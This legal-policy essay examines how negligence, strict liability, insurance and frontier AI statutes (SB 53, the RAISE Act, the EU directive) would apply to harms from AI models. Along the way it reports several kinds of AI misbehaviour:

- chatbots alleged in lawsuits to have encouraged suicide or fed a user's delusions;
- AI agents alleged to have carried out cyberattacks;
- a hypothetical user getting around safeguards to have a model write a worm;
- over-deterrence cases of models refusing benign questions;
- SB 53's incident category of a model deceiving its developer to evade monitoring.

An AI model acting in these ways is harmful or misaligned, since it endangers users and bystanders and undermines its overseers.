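The defense can also use the uncertainty. Mandagere reports that the UK taskforce suggested a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict the system's failure. When the behavior comes from machine learning and even the developers did not know how it arose, the taskforce expected courts to look at the data that went into the system and how the developer tested its output. Courts would then still consider the missing repeat test.

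### What the court compares the developer with

Because nobody can estimate the values in Hand's formula with much confidence, courts rely on evidence they can look up, such as industry practice, statutes, technical standards and the company's own rules.

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a departure from industry standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If the company's rivals all repeat their tests after a patch, the hospital has nearly proved breach. Following custom protects a defendant less reliably, mainly because of another of Hand's opinions, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that led other captains to take shelter. Radios were cheap and fairly reliable, but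 they were not yet standard on tugs. Hand still held the tugs' owners responsible, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and courts decide what care requires.

This case helps less than people sometimes suppose against an industry whose members are all equally lax. Some tugs did carry radios, and Hand thought their owners had been right and the others too slack, so his remark about a whole calling went further than the facts. A plaintiff who can find one careful developer is in the position of the barge owners. If there is no careful developer, she can still cite Hand's principle, but she has to prove, probably through expert witnesses, that a precaution nobody took was available and worth its cost.

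An essay in Noema gives a bleak assessment of her chances. It argues that if OpenAI does the standard testing and safety training before a release, a court probably won't hold it liable when someone gets around the safeguards to run an enormous scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. This seems right as a prediction about most cases but too strong as a statement of law. The hospital has a good answer, which is that repeating the test is a known technique and this company had already run it once.

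The difficult cases are those in which no known technique would have prevented the harm. If nobody has found a way to make a model reliably refuse to help with cyberattacks, the plaintiff can't fault the developer for leaving out an effective safeguard. The plaintiff then has to argue that a reasonable developer wouldn't have released the model at all, and the jury would have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits. SB 1047's list of relevant considerations, which included a comparison with rivals, would not have settled this question either.

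Courts could also weaken *The T.J. Hooper* by treating AI engineers as professionals. English judges ask whether a professional acted as a reasonable body of the profession would have, and American judges give similar weight to custom among doctors. Applied to AI developers, such a rule would come close to letting a handful of companies set their own standard of care. The taskforce discussed this rule for professionals who use AI, such as lawyers and radiologists, and there seems to be little reason to extend it to the companies that build the models.

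A statute can set a firmer benchmark than custom. Violating one can even be conclusive evidence of negligence, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that this is true only if the legislature meant the statute to protect victims against the sort of harm that occurred. The violation must also have caused the harm. Suppose the company is a large developer under SB 53, and its safety protocol promised a full retest after every patch. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their protocols, so the hospital could argue that skipping the retest broke a safety statute. The company would answer that the legislature gave enforcement to the attorney general and didn't write the law for private plaintiffs. If the company's only violation was reporting the October attack late, the violation would not help the hospital's case, because a prompt report could not have prevented the attack.

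The taskforce called industry guidance and expert evidence a "useful yardstick" and gave the AI Standards Hub, a British collection of AI standards, as an example. Such guidance helps most when it is specific. If a standard only requires a company to assess and document its risks, a jury can check whether the company did so, but can't use the standard to decide whether three successes in 400 attempts is an acceptable result.

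The company's own protocol can be evidence for either side. If the protocol required a retest, the hospital will ask why nobody ran one. If it didn't, the company will say that its engineers followed a carefully considered procedure exactly. The Tumbler Ridge suits involve a similar dispute. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the killer's account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case did not reach its threshold for notifying the police. A jury could find that OpenAI followed its own rule and that the rule was unreasonable.

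American courts usually admit a company's internal rules as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard, partly to avoid punishing companies that promise more than the law requires. The taskforce's statement raises the same worry by suggesting that a company building an application on top of a model may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has released updates to address risks. A&O Shearman found this surprising, since it seems to reward doing nothing, but concluded that companies would probably still have more reason to update than not. A developer that sees a danger and does nothing about it makes harm more likely, and looks worse in court if it did have a duty of care.

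### The criminal and the other ways he could have done it

The hospital must still show that the company's carelessness caused the damage, and proving that the model wrote the worm is not enough. The company breached its duty by not running a second test, so the hospital has to prove that this test would probably have exposed the fourth weakness and that fixing it would have stopped the criminal. A second round of 400 attempts might well have missed the weakness.

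Here AI plaintiffs have an advantage over most plaintiffs. If the company kept a copy of the April version of the model, an expert can run it thousands of times, with and without a particular safeguard, whereas nobody can repeat the *Anna C*'s voyage with an attendant aboard. The taskforce mentioned such simulations as a way to fill gaps in the evidence. If a gap exists because the company failed to keep records it should have kept, an English court may read the claimant's evidence generously and the company's critically.

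The hospital will find it harder to answer the argument that the criminal could have got what he needed elsewhere. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. Whether or not this works as a legal defense, a causal version of the argument would apply to a worm or a pathogen.

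Suppose experts estimate that out of 100 criminals like this one, 30 would manage to build a working worm using search engines, forums and other tools, and 50 would manage it with the company's model. The model accounts for 20 of the 50 successes, or 40%, so any one successful criminal would more likely than not have succeeded without it. The hospital loses, although the model increased the number of successful attacks by two-thirds. American courts have often reasoned this way in suits over toxic chemicals, where plaintiffs may have to show that exposure at least doubled their risk.

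Lax rivals also help the company because it can argue that the criminal would have switched to a competitor's model if its own had refused. The competitor could make the same argument in its own defense.

English courts have occasionally relaxed the rule. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven*, science could not show what would have happened without the defendant's breach, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for the breach to have materially increased the risk of injury. The taskforce thought a court might reason similarly about AI because it is opaque. But courts have so far confined *Fairchild* to personal injury, so it might more readily help a patient injured by a scanner's failure than the hospital that owns the scanner.

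Even if the hospital proves that the model made the difference, the company can argue that the criminal's decision was an intervening cause, a later act that shifts legal responsibility for the harm away from the company. According to Van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend in American law is to accept this argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the third party's misuse. In most states, then, the two sides will argue about foreseeability again, as they did over duty, though some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse.

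The starting point in English law favors a developer whose model is misused. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the taskforce compared the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will stab people but is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. A&O Shearman objects that misuse of an AI model can have far more serious and widespread consequences than misuse of a knife.

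The comparison with knives is also weak because a knife maker loses control of the knife when it sells it, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. The taskforce thought a developer unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. A company that hosts its own model nearly always has some power to prevent misuse, so the second exception might cover a large share of real cases. A company that publishes its weights gives up that power and could then rely on the comparison with knives, which is odd because nobody can recall a published model.

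The taskforce also said that the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be before a developer was liable for misuse. This makes sense because a developer is less able to foresee any particular use of a tool that has many. But frontier AI laws apply to general-purpose models because their range of uses is part of the danger, and a developer that has tested whether its model can write computer worms can hardly claim that it never considered that misuse.

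The English position reverses if the model launched the attack by itself, without a criminal's involvement. The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It compared such a system to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation even when the child acts deliberately. On this view, an English court would be more likely to hold OpenAI liable for cyberattacks by its own agents, the subject of the suit by California's attorney general, than for a user's crime.

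### What courts have ruled about chatbots

The most cited ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida. A mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had used the company's chatbots. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a service, not a product. They also argued that the mother had not alleged a legal duty, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In May 2025 the judge let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go forward. The judge was also not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

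Lawyers disagree about what the ruling decided. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) quote the order as treating the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The quoted words support McWaters and Stubblefield, but the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a stage at which a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. The parties settled before anyone had to prove them, and other courts don't have to follow the decision.

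*Raine v. OpenAI*, in San Francisco's state court, has resolved fewer legal questions. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and told him about methods. They are suing for negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. On February 3, an order in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined the suit to others for coordinated handling, twelve in all by National Law Review's count. The order did not decide duty, defect or causation. In May, National Law Review still listed whether the chatbot is a product among the unsettled questions.

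One of the coordinated suits is closer to the hospital's position, because the victim was not the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing OpenAI, and his estate sued separately in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that on April 13, 2026, a federal judge allowed his estate's suit to continue alongside hers. The judge ruled on whether the two suits overlapped too much and did not decide whether OpenAI owed the mother a duty.

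The suits over Tumbler Ridge and Florida State come closest to criminal misuse, and both are at an early stage. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has yet to rule on OpenAI's November motion to dismiss or on an earlier request to move the litigation to British Columbia. She scheduled argument on that request for December 17, 2026. In the Florida cases, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November the company asked the court to dismiss the new versions (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

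The reasoning about products would apply fairly well to catastrophic misuse. The *Garcia* judge distinguished features the chatbot lacked, such as age checks and a way to report problems, from the ideas it expressed, according to Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*. A missing safeguard against worm code is a similar omission. A California judge made much the same distinction in June 2026 when upholding a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a minor, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects an appeal court to overturn that ruling. If the reasoning survives, it would benefit bystanders as well as customers, since American product liability law generally lets bystanders sue if they are injured.

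Much less carries over on the question of duty. Garcia's son and Adam Raine were users, hurt while using a chatbot in ways its maker could observe, and no criminal was involved. The two shooting cases do involve criminals and strangers, but the allegations concern what OpenAI knew, or should have noticed, about one user. A ruling that OpenAI should have called the police would do little to settle whether a developer may release a model that some unknown person could use to attack a hospital. The hospital's claim would be affected more if a court ruled that OpenAI owed the victims nothing because the killer was a third party, since that reasoning would count against the hospital too.

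## Where negligence fails for catastrophic harm, and the strict-liability alternative

A frontier developer that lost the worm case could pay for the hospital scanners, which cost a few million dollars, and negligence law works tolerably well for harm on that scale. It works much worse when a model's failure could kill thousands of people or cost more than the developer owns.

### Losses larger than the company

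Suppose a developer has $100 billion of assets, and its model has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $5 billion a year. A court can't take more than the company has, so the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million a year, a tenth of society's. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

Suppose the company could take a precaution that costs $300 million a year and lowers the chance to 4 in 1,000. This would reduce society's expected losses by $1 billion a year, so under Hand's formula the company should take it. But if the company must pay for any catastrophe regardless of fault, the precaution reduces its expected payments by only $100 million a year, so the company is better off without it.

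Negligence can do better here. A careful company owes nothing, so spending $300 million on the precaution removes its entire $500 million of expected liability. This works only if the court knows about the precaution and holds a company that omitted it liable for the entire catastrophe. In the example, four out of five catastrophes would have happened even with the precaution. If the company can show that, it is not liable under the more-likely-than-not standard and pays nothing for its carelessness. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also thinks that insolvency is probably a smaller problem under negligence than under strict liability. He still considers it severe, because courts make mistakes and litigation is expensive.

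Once a company learns that it has caused a ruinous harm, it has little left to protect. Before it loses the lawsuit, it might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and is particularly worried about it because developers are already racing one another.

Only very large losses would ruin the biggest companies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at hundreds of billions of dollars each, and thought it extremely unlikely that an extra $20 billion liability would bankrupt any of them. A $1 trillion judgment would exceed each company's net assets. Smaller developers own mostly software and know-how, which creditors can't easily sell.

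### Careful companies and hidden evidence

In negligence cases, courts judge how carefully someone acted, and rarely whether they should have acted at all. Economists separate the level of care from the level of activity. For a driver, as Trout explains, care is how cautiously she drives each mile, and activity is how many miles she drives. A careful driver pays nothing for the accidents that care can't prevent, so negligence law gives her no reason to drive less. In the *Anna C* case, Hand considered whether somebody should have been aboard the barge, but not whether the barge's trips were worth their risks.

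Suppose a developer would earn $2 billion from releasing a model, but the release would cause $3 billion of expected harm to other people even if the developer took every precaution a court would demand. If nobody else benefits, the release makes society $1 billion poorer. Under negligence, the developer would take the precautions and release the model anyway, because it would not be liable for the remaining harm. A jury could in principle find the release itself unreasonable, but few juries could put a value on everything a general-purpose model does.

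Even if a developer was careless, that may be hard to prove. The plaintiff needs expert witnesses, and Ramakrishnan points out that many of the best-qualified people outside the companies used to work for them. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still hold shares. Independent testing groups also depend on developers for access to their models. These ties give even honest experts reasons to turn down a plaintiff's lawyer.

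Compensation after a catastrophe also comes too late to serve most of its usual purposes. Courts normally refine the standard of care gradually, through verdicts on many small accidents that later defendants can learn from. A pandemic started with a model's help might leave no solvent defendant, and courts might have no comparable earlier cases to draw on. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns of a related problem in ordinary cases, where early rulings could steer AI's development in unintended ways because norms around it are still forming.

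### Ramakrishnan's defense of negligence

Ramakrishnan accepts most of these criticisms but still thinks negligence should be the foundation of tort law for AI, for two main reasons. First, negligence already applies to a developer that lets thieves steal its model, or that uses a dangerous model internally and loses control of it. Product liability may not cover either case, because it usually requires a commercial sale or distribution. Second, negligence allows a court to consider a model's benefits to people who never pay for it.

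He proposes that courts recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be serious crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. At present, a consumer defrauded by a carelessly built AI sales agent may have no claim against the developer, because the loss is purely economic.

He also wants a "malfunction doctrine". If a model urges a user to kill himself, or tells a psychotic user that his mother is plotting against him, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, because the jury could infer it from the behavior itself. In the clearest cases, plaintiffs wouldn't need to find expert witnesses. The doctrine would probably do little for the hospital, since a model that writes code at the request of a user who has worked around its safeguards hasn't malfunctioned as obviously.

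Neither change addresses what seems to be Ramakrishnan's most serious objection to relying on tort law. A developer that investigates its model's dangers creates documents that plaintiffs can later use against it, so liability gives it some reason not to investigate. This problem is more serious for AI than for industries that outsiders understand well, because society relies on AI companies themselves to find out how dangerous their models are. He concludes that liability alone is "in certain respects perverse".

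He lists some ways legislatures could soften the effect. Courts could award extra damages against a developer that caused harm and had not hired independent evaluators. After certain catastrophes, directors could be personally liable if the company had skipped a concrete precaution that a comparable rival used and that might have prevented the harm. He doubts any such change would be enough, and wants officials or independent experts to have legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

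He has changed his mind since September 2024, when he suggested in a *Wall Street Journal* article that detailed regulation might be premature and that the country should build on tort law instead. He now writes that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging while the science of AI safety remains immature.

### Weil's case for strict liability

The main alternative to negligence is strict liability, which American law already imposes for "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Anyone who does either must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. Weil would treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

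Strict liability would fix the activity problem. The developer that expected to earn $2 billion and do $3 billion of harm would have to count the harm as its own cost, and if it could pay, it would cancel the release. No court would need to judge whether its tests were good enough. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, claims that liability therefore directly addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI, while van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

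Courts acting on their own would have trouble imposing strict liability on AI developers. Ramakrishnan notes that the Restatement (Third) excludes any activity in common usage from the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, and capable models are spreading quickly. Judges have also generally refused to apply the doctrine to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. They don't treat selling a gun as abnormally dangerous, for example, because the danger comes from its misuse. A developer that sells access to a model looks more like a gun dealer than someone who uses dynamite, at least when a criminal does the damage.

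Strict liability does not solve the problem that a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Weil's solution is punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says the two main failings of current law are the limits on these damages and the need to prove negligence. He would have courts award punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where a model causes a smaller harm of a kind that could have been a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the catastrophe it risked while it still has the money.

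This could work if near misses are common enough that the developer can pay the added damages. For example, a developer with $100 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss ignores $900 billion of that loss, or $900 million a year in expectation. If near misses are fifty times as likely as the catastrophe, at 5% a year, a court should add $900 million ÷ 0.05 = $18 billion to the damages for each one. The company can pay that, and the threat of having to do so restores the missing incentive. But if near misses are no likelier than the catastrophe, the court would have to add $900 billion, and the company is judgment-proof again. For this company, the method fails once the chance of a near miss falls below about 1 in 100 a year.

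In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely. Companies might also learn to prevent the warning shots without making the catastrophe less likely. The answer proposed in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* is to tie damages to how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is right in theory, but a court would have to estimate the effect of a precaution on an event that has never happened.

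The constitutional limit on punitive damages is also an obstacle. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards significantly above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages will satisfy the Constitution. If the near miss did $200 million of damage, an $18 billion punitive award would be 90 times the compensation, so a court would need a persuasive reason to treat near misses differently.

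Weil would add measures that need legislation. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses compulsory insurance for training and deploying advanced systems, and a safety fund that would take a share of punitive damages. By February 2026, Weil wanted insurance requirements to rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's announcement of a talk (2026).

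### Two model bills

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published two model bills for state legislatures. A model bill has no legal force until a legislature passes it.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would impose strict liability, and section 5(a) removes the doubts about existing doctrine by declaring frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity. It applies once a model causes at least one of these:

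- 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

The hospital's ruined scanners probably wouldn't qualify. A worm that disabled hospitals across a state probably would.

Deaths and injuries count toward the threshold if they come from one event or from a developer's models over any twelve months. A hundred separate suicides in a year would therefore meet the threshold if plaintiffs could prove that one company's chatbots caused them, although people would not ordinarily call them a single catastrophe.

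Under section 5(c), every frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model's capabilities or release is liable for the whole loss and can then seek shares from the others. Section 6 exempts deployers, cloud providers, universities and users, unless a frontier developer controls them. Section 7 cancels contracts that make a customer cover the developer's liability under the act. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model would therefore face much less liability than the model's developer.

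Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) supports strict liability partly because "victims can't prove what they can't see" when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. The bill relieves victims of proving carelessness or a defect, but they must still show that the model caused the harm. If a criminal would probably have built a computer worm without the model, strict liability wouldn't help the victim.

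The bill also does not require insurance or provide for punitive damages. A developer with $100 billion in assets could still pay only a tenth of a $1 trillion loss. The bill would work best for harms that exceed its thresholds but not the developer's assets, a range that includes some terrible events.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* has no catastrophe threshold. Section 4 classifies a frontier model as a product, which settles a question *Garcia* left open for other cases. Section 5 treats the developer as the manufacturer unless the developer proves that someone else changed the model in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that the change caused the harm.

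The plaintiff must still show a defect, and section 7 lists what a court should consider. The list includes safeguards "reasonably robust" against foreseeable attempts to bypass them, testing "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence", and repeat tests after further training. If engineers in the worm case retrained the model to patch it but didn't test it again, that omission would be evidence of a defect. Because the list uses "reasonable" so often, this standard closely resembles negligence. The list would still help plaintiffs, because they could point to a specific omission without first persuading a court that it mattered. Following industry practice or a regulation would not by itself protect a defendant.

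Section 7(f) probably helps plaintiffs more than the change of label does. Developers must keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and if they fail to produce them, the court may infer that the missing records were unfavorable to them. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry, since destroying evidence would expose a developer to that inference. A developer that never ran a revealing test would have no results to produce, but the lack of testing would itself count against it.

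### Europe's revised directive

The European Union enacted something similar in its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024. The directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

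Companies keep several defenses under the directive. The most important for frontier AI applies when nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under the manufacturer's control. A developer may therefore escape liability, as it might in negligence, if it releases a model with a dangerous ability that no existing test could reveal. The directive lets countries remove this defense in some circumstances. But a developer that still hosts and updates the model can't rely only on what was known at release. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

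The directive leaves a large gap in the worm case. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive doesn't cover damage to property that people use exclusively for professional purposes, so the hospital would get nothing for its scanners. An injured patient might get compensation, and the criminal's part in the harm would not in itself reduce the company's liability for a defect.

The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants who do have to prove fault, perhaps including the hospital. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, on certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission abandoned the proposal, so these claims depend on each country's own rules.

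### What strict liability might suppress

The release in the earlier example, which would earn $2 billion and do $3 billion of expected harm, might also bring $4 billion of benefits to people who don't pay for them, such as patients whose doctors make better diagnoses. Society would then gain $3 billion overall, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel the release, because it would pay for all the harm and collect only part of the benefit. This is Ramakrishnan's central objection to strict liability. He thinks it is especially strong for general-purpose models, whose benefits spread widely.

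Weil's answer is to subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change what the model does. If a user asks for code that could help either defend a network or attack it, even a heavily subsidized company would prefer that its model refuse, since refusing does the company little harm and the code might lead to a lawsuit. To correct this, the government would have to pay for particular answers to particular kinds of questions, and nobody knows how to run such a scheme.

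He gives other examples of over-deterrence, including a chatbot that stops answering questions about safe doses of a common medicine because some users will harm themselves. Such cases are persuasive against strict liability for everything a model does, but less so against the institute's catastrophe bill, which covers small harms only through its twelve-month clause. The bill also avoids most of his objection that no clear line separates abnormally dangerous capabilities from merely useful ones, because a court would look mainly at what the model did.

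Open models are the harder case because the developer no longer controls the copies. Section 5(d) still makes a developer that publishes its weights strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model for five years. A cautious company would probably keep its strongest models closed, although the five-year limit could be read as a concession, since section 5 sets no such limit for models that stay on the company's servers.

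That might be the right result for a model that can design a pathogen, but it is less clearly right for one that finds weaknesses in software. Ramakrishnan argues that once many models have this ability, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. Open weights also allow independent safety research and reduce the power of a few companies. Negligence lets a court weigh all this, but the resulting uncertainty makes it a weak deterrent.

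### When insurers would make developers more careful

Insurers might supply some of the discipline that courts can't. They can charge riskier companies more, inspect them, refuse cover or fund safety research. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once somebody else pays for their losses. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, asks when the discipline outweighs the moral hazard. He finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes and spread good practice, while others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged box-checking and the hiding of information.

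He expects insurers to improve care most where the market and ordinary liability do least to encourage it. For AI, that means catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customer. In routine cases, customers punish a company whose product keeps failing them, so insurers have less to correct.

Insurers currently avoid most of this part of the risk. Trout finds that standard policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. He estimates that the most coverage any company can buy commercially is about $20 billion.

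That ceiling limits what an insurer can achieve. The earlier precaution cost $300 million a year and removed a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss. It would save an insurer with $20 billion at stake $20 million a year and the developer $100 million, which together is far less than the precaution costs. Trout agrees that insurers would do little about the insolvency of the biggest developers. He expects them to do more about other causes of carelessness, such as founders' overconfidence, the race for market share, and each company's reluctance to pay for safety research that rivals could copy.

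In his view, simply requiring every developer to hold some insurance could make matters worse, because companies would buy broad, shallow policies for routine losses. He prefers a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks. A single specialized insurer would cover every developer, and ideally the developers would own it jointly. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, since one company's disaster would cost them all money. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through its own insurance subsidiary, which would have little independence.

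Someone would still have to bear the losses above the ceiling. Kierans and colleagues point out that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the US nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it, but did not limit the damage an accident could do. Trout has suggested that the government insure AI losses above the ceiling and charge developers premiums that reflect their risk. To set those premiums, officials would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, with little more experience to draw on than a jury has.

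## What the enacted frontier AI laws require of developers

The frontier safety laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed require large developers to write a safety protocol, publish it and follow it, without anyone having to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The European Union also requires developers to reduce the risk itself. As of December 2026, only California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act are in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

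| Law | Who is covered | Level of safety required | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers using more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | None beyond the developer's own protocol | Attorney general, with incident reports going to an emergency office | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | None beyond the developer's own protocol | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
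| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with audits for large ones | None beyond the developer's own protocol | Private auditors every year from 2028, and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Must assess and mitigate systemic risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

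### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety protocol. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models inside the company.

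The developer chooses the thresholds and the safeguards, and the law sets no minimum for either. A company that never uses outside assessors could probably satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it never uses them. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model, but the law doesn't require any particular decision. A company would not breach its framework by releasing a model that failed its own tests if the framework allows such a release.

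Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a model. For smaller companies, the report contains little more than the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, but the public can't obtain these summaries.

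The rule on false statements comes closest to a standard about evidence. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The rule exempts a statement made in good faith that was also "reasonable under the circumstances", so an executive who sincerely announces that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen also needs some reasonable ground for believing it. But the rule covers only claims a company makes. If a company reports that its tests were brief and that it isn't sure what the model can do, it has told the truth and may still release the model.

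SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

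Only the last of these incidents can occur without anyone being harmed. If thieves copy a model's weights but have not yet hurt anyone with them, this law does not require the developer to report the theft, whereas SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours. This gap is serious because a warning is most useful between the theft and the first attack. Developers must report qualifying incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

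SB 53 assigns no agency to inspect developers routinely, so its whistleblower rules matter a good deal. They protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable superior if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The second ground is useful when a company follows its protocol but the protocol is bad. If the employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Engineers outside the safety team have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

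Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and report quarterly to officers and directors.

Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year and 0.002% for one that takes in $50 billion. The penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that publishes no transparency report breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

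### The ban that New York removed

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began as a much stricter bill. An early print, published by the New York State Senate, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through a model acting with limited human intervention. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model. The print also required appropriate safeguards and annual independent audits, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

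Governor Kathy Hochul approved a later print on December 19, 2025. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* explains that she did so on condition that the legislature pass amendments the two had agreed on. These amendments brought the act closer to SB 53. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed and replaced the entire article Hochul had approved. She signed it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

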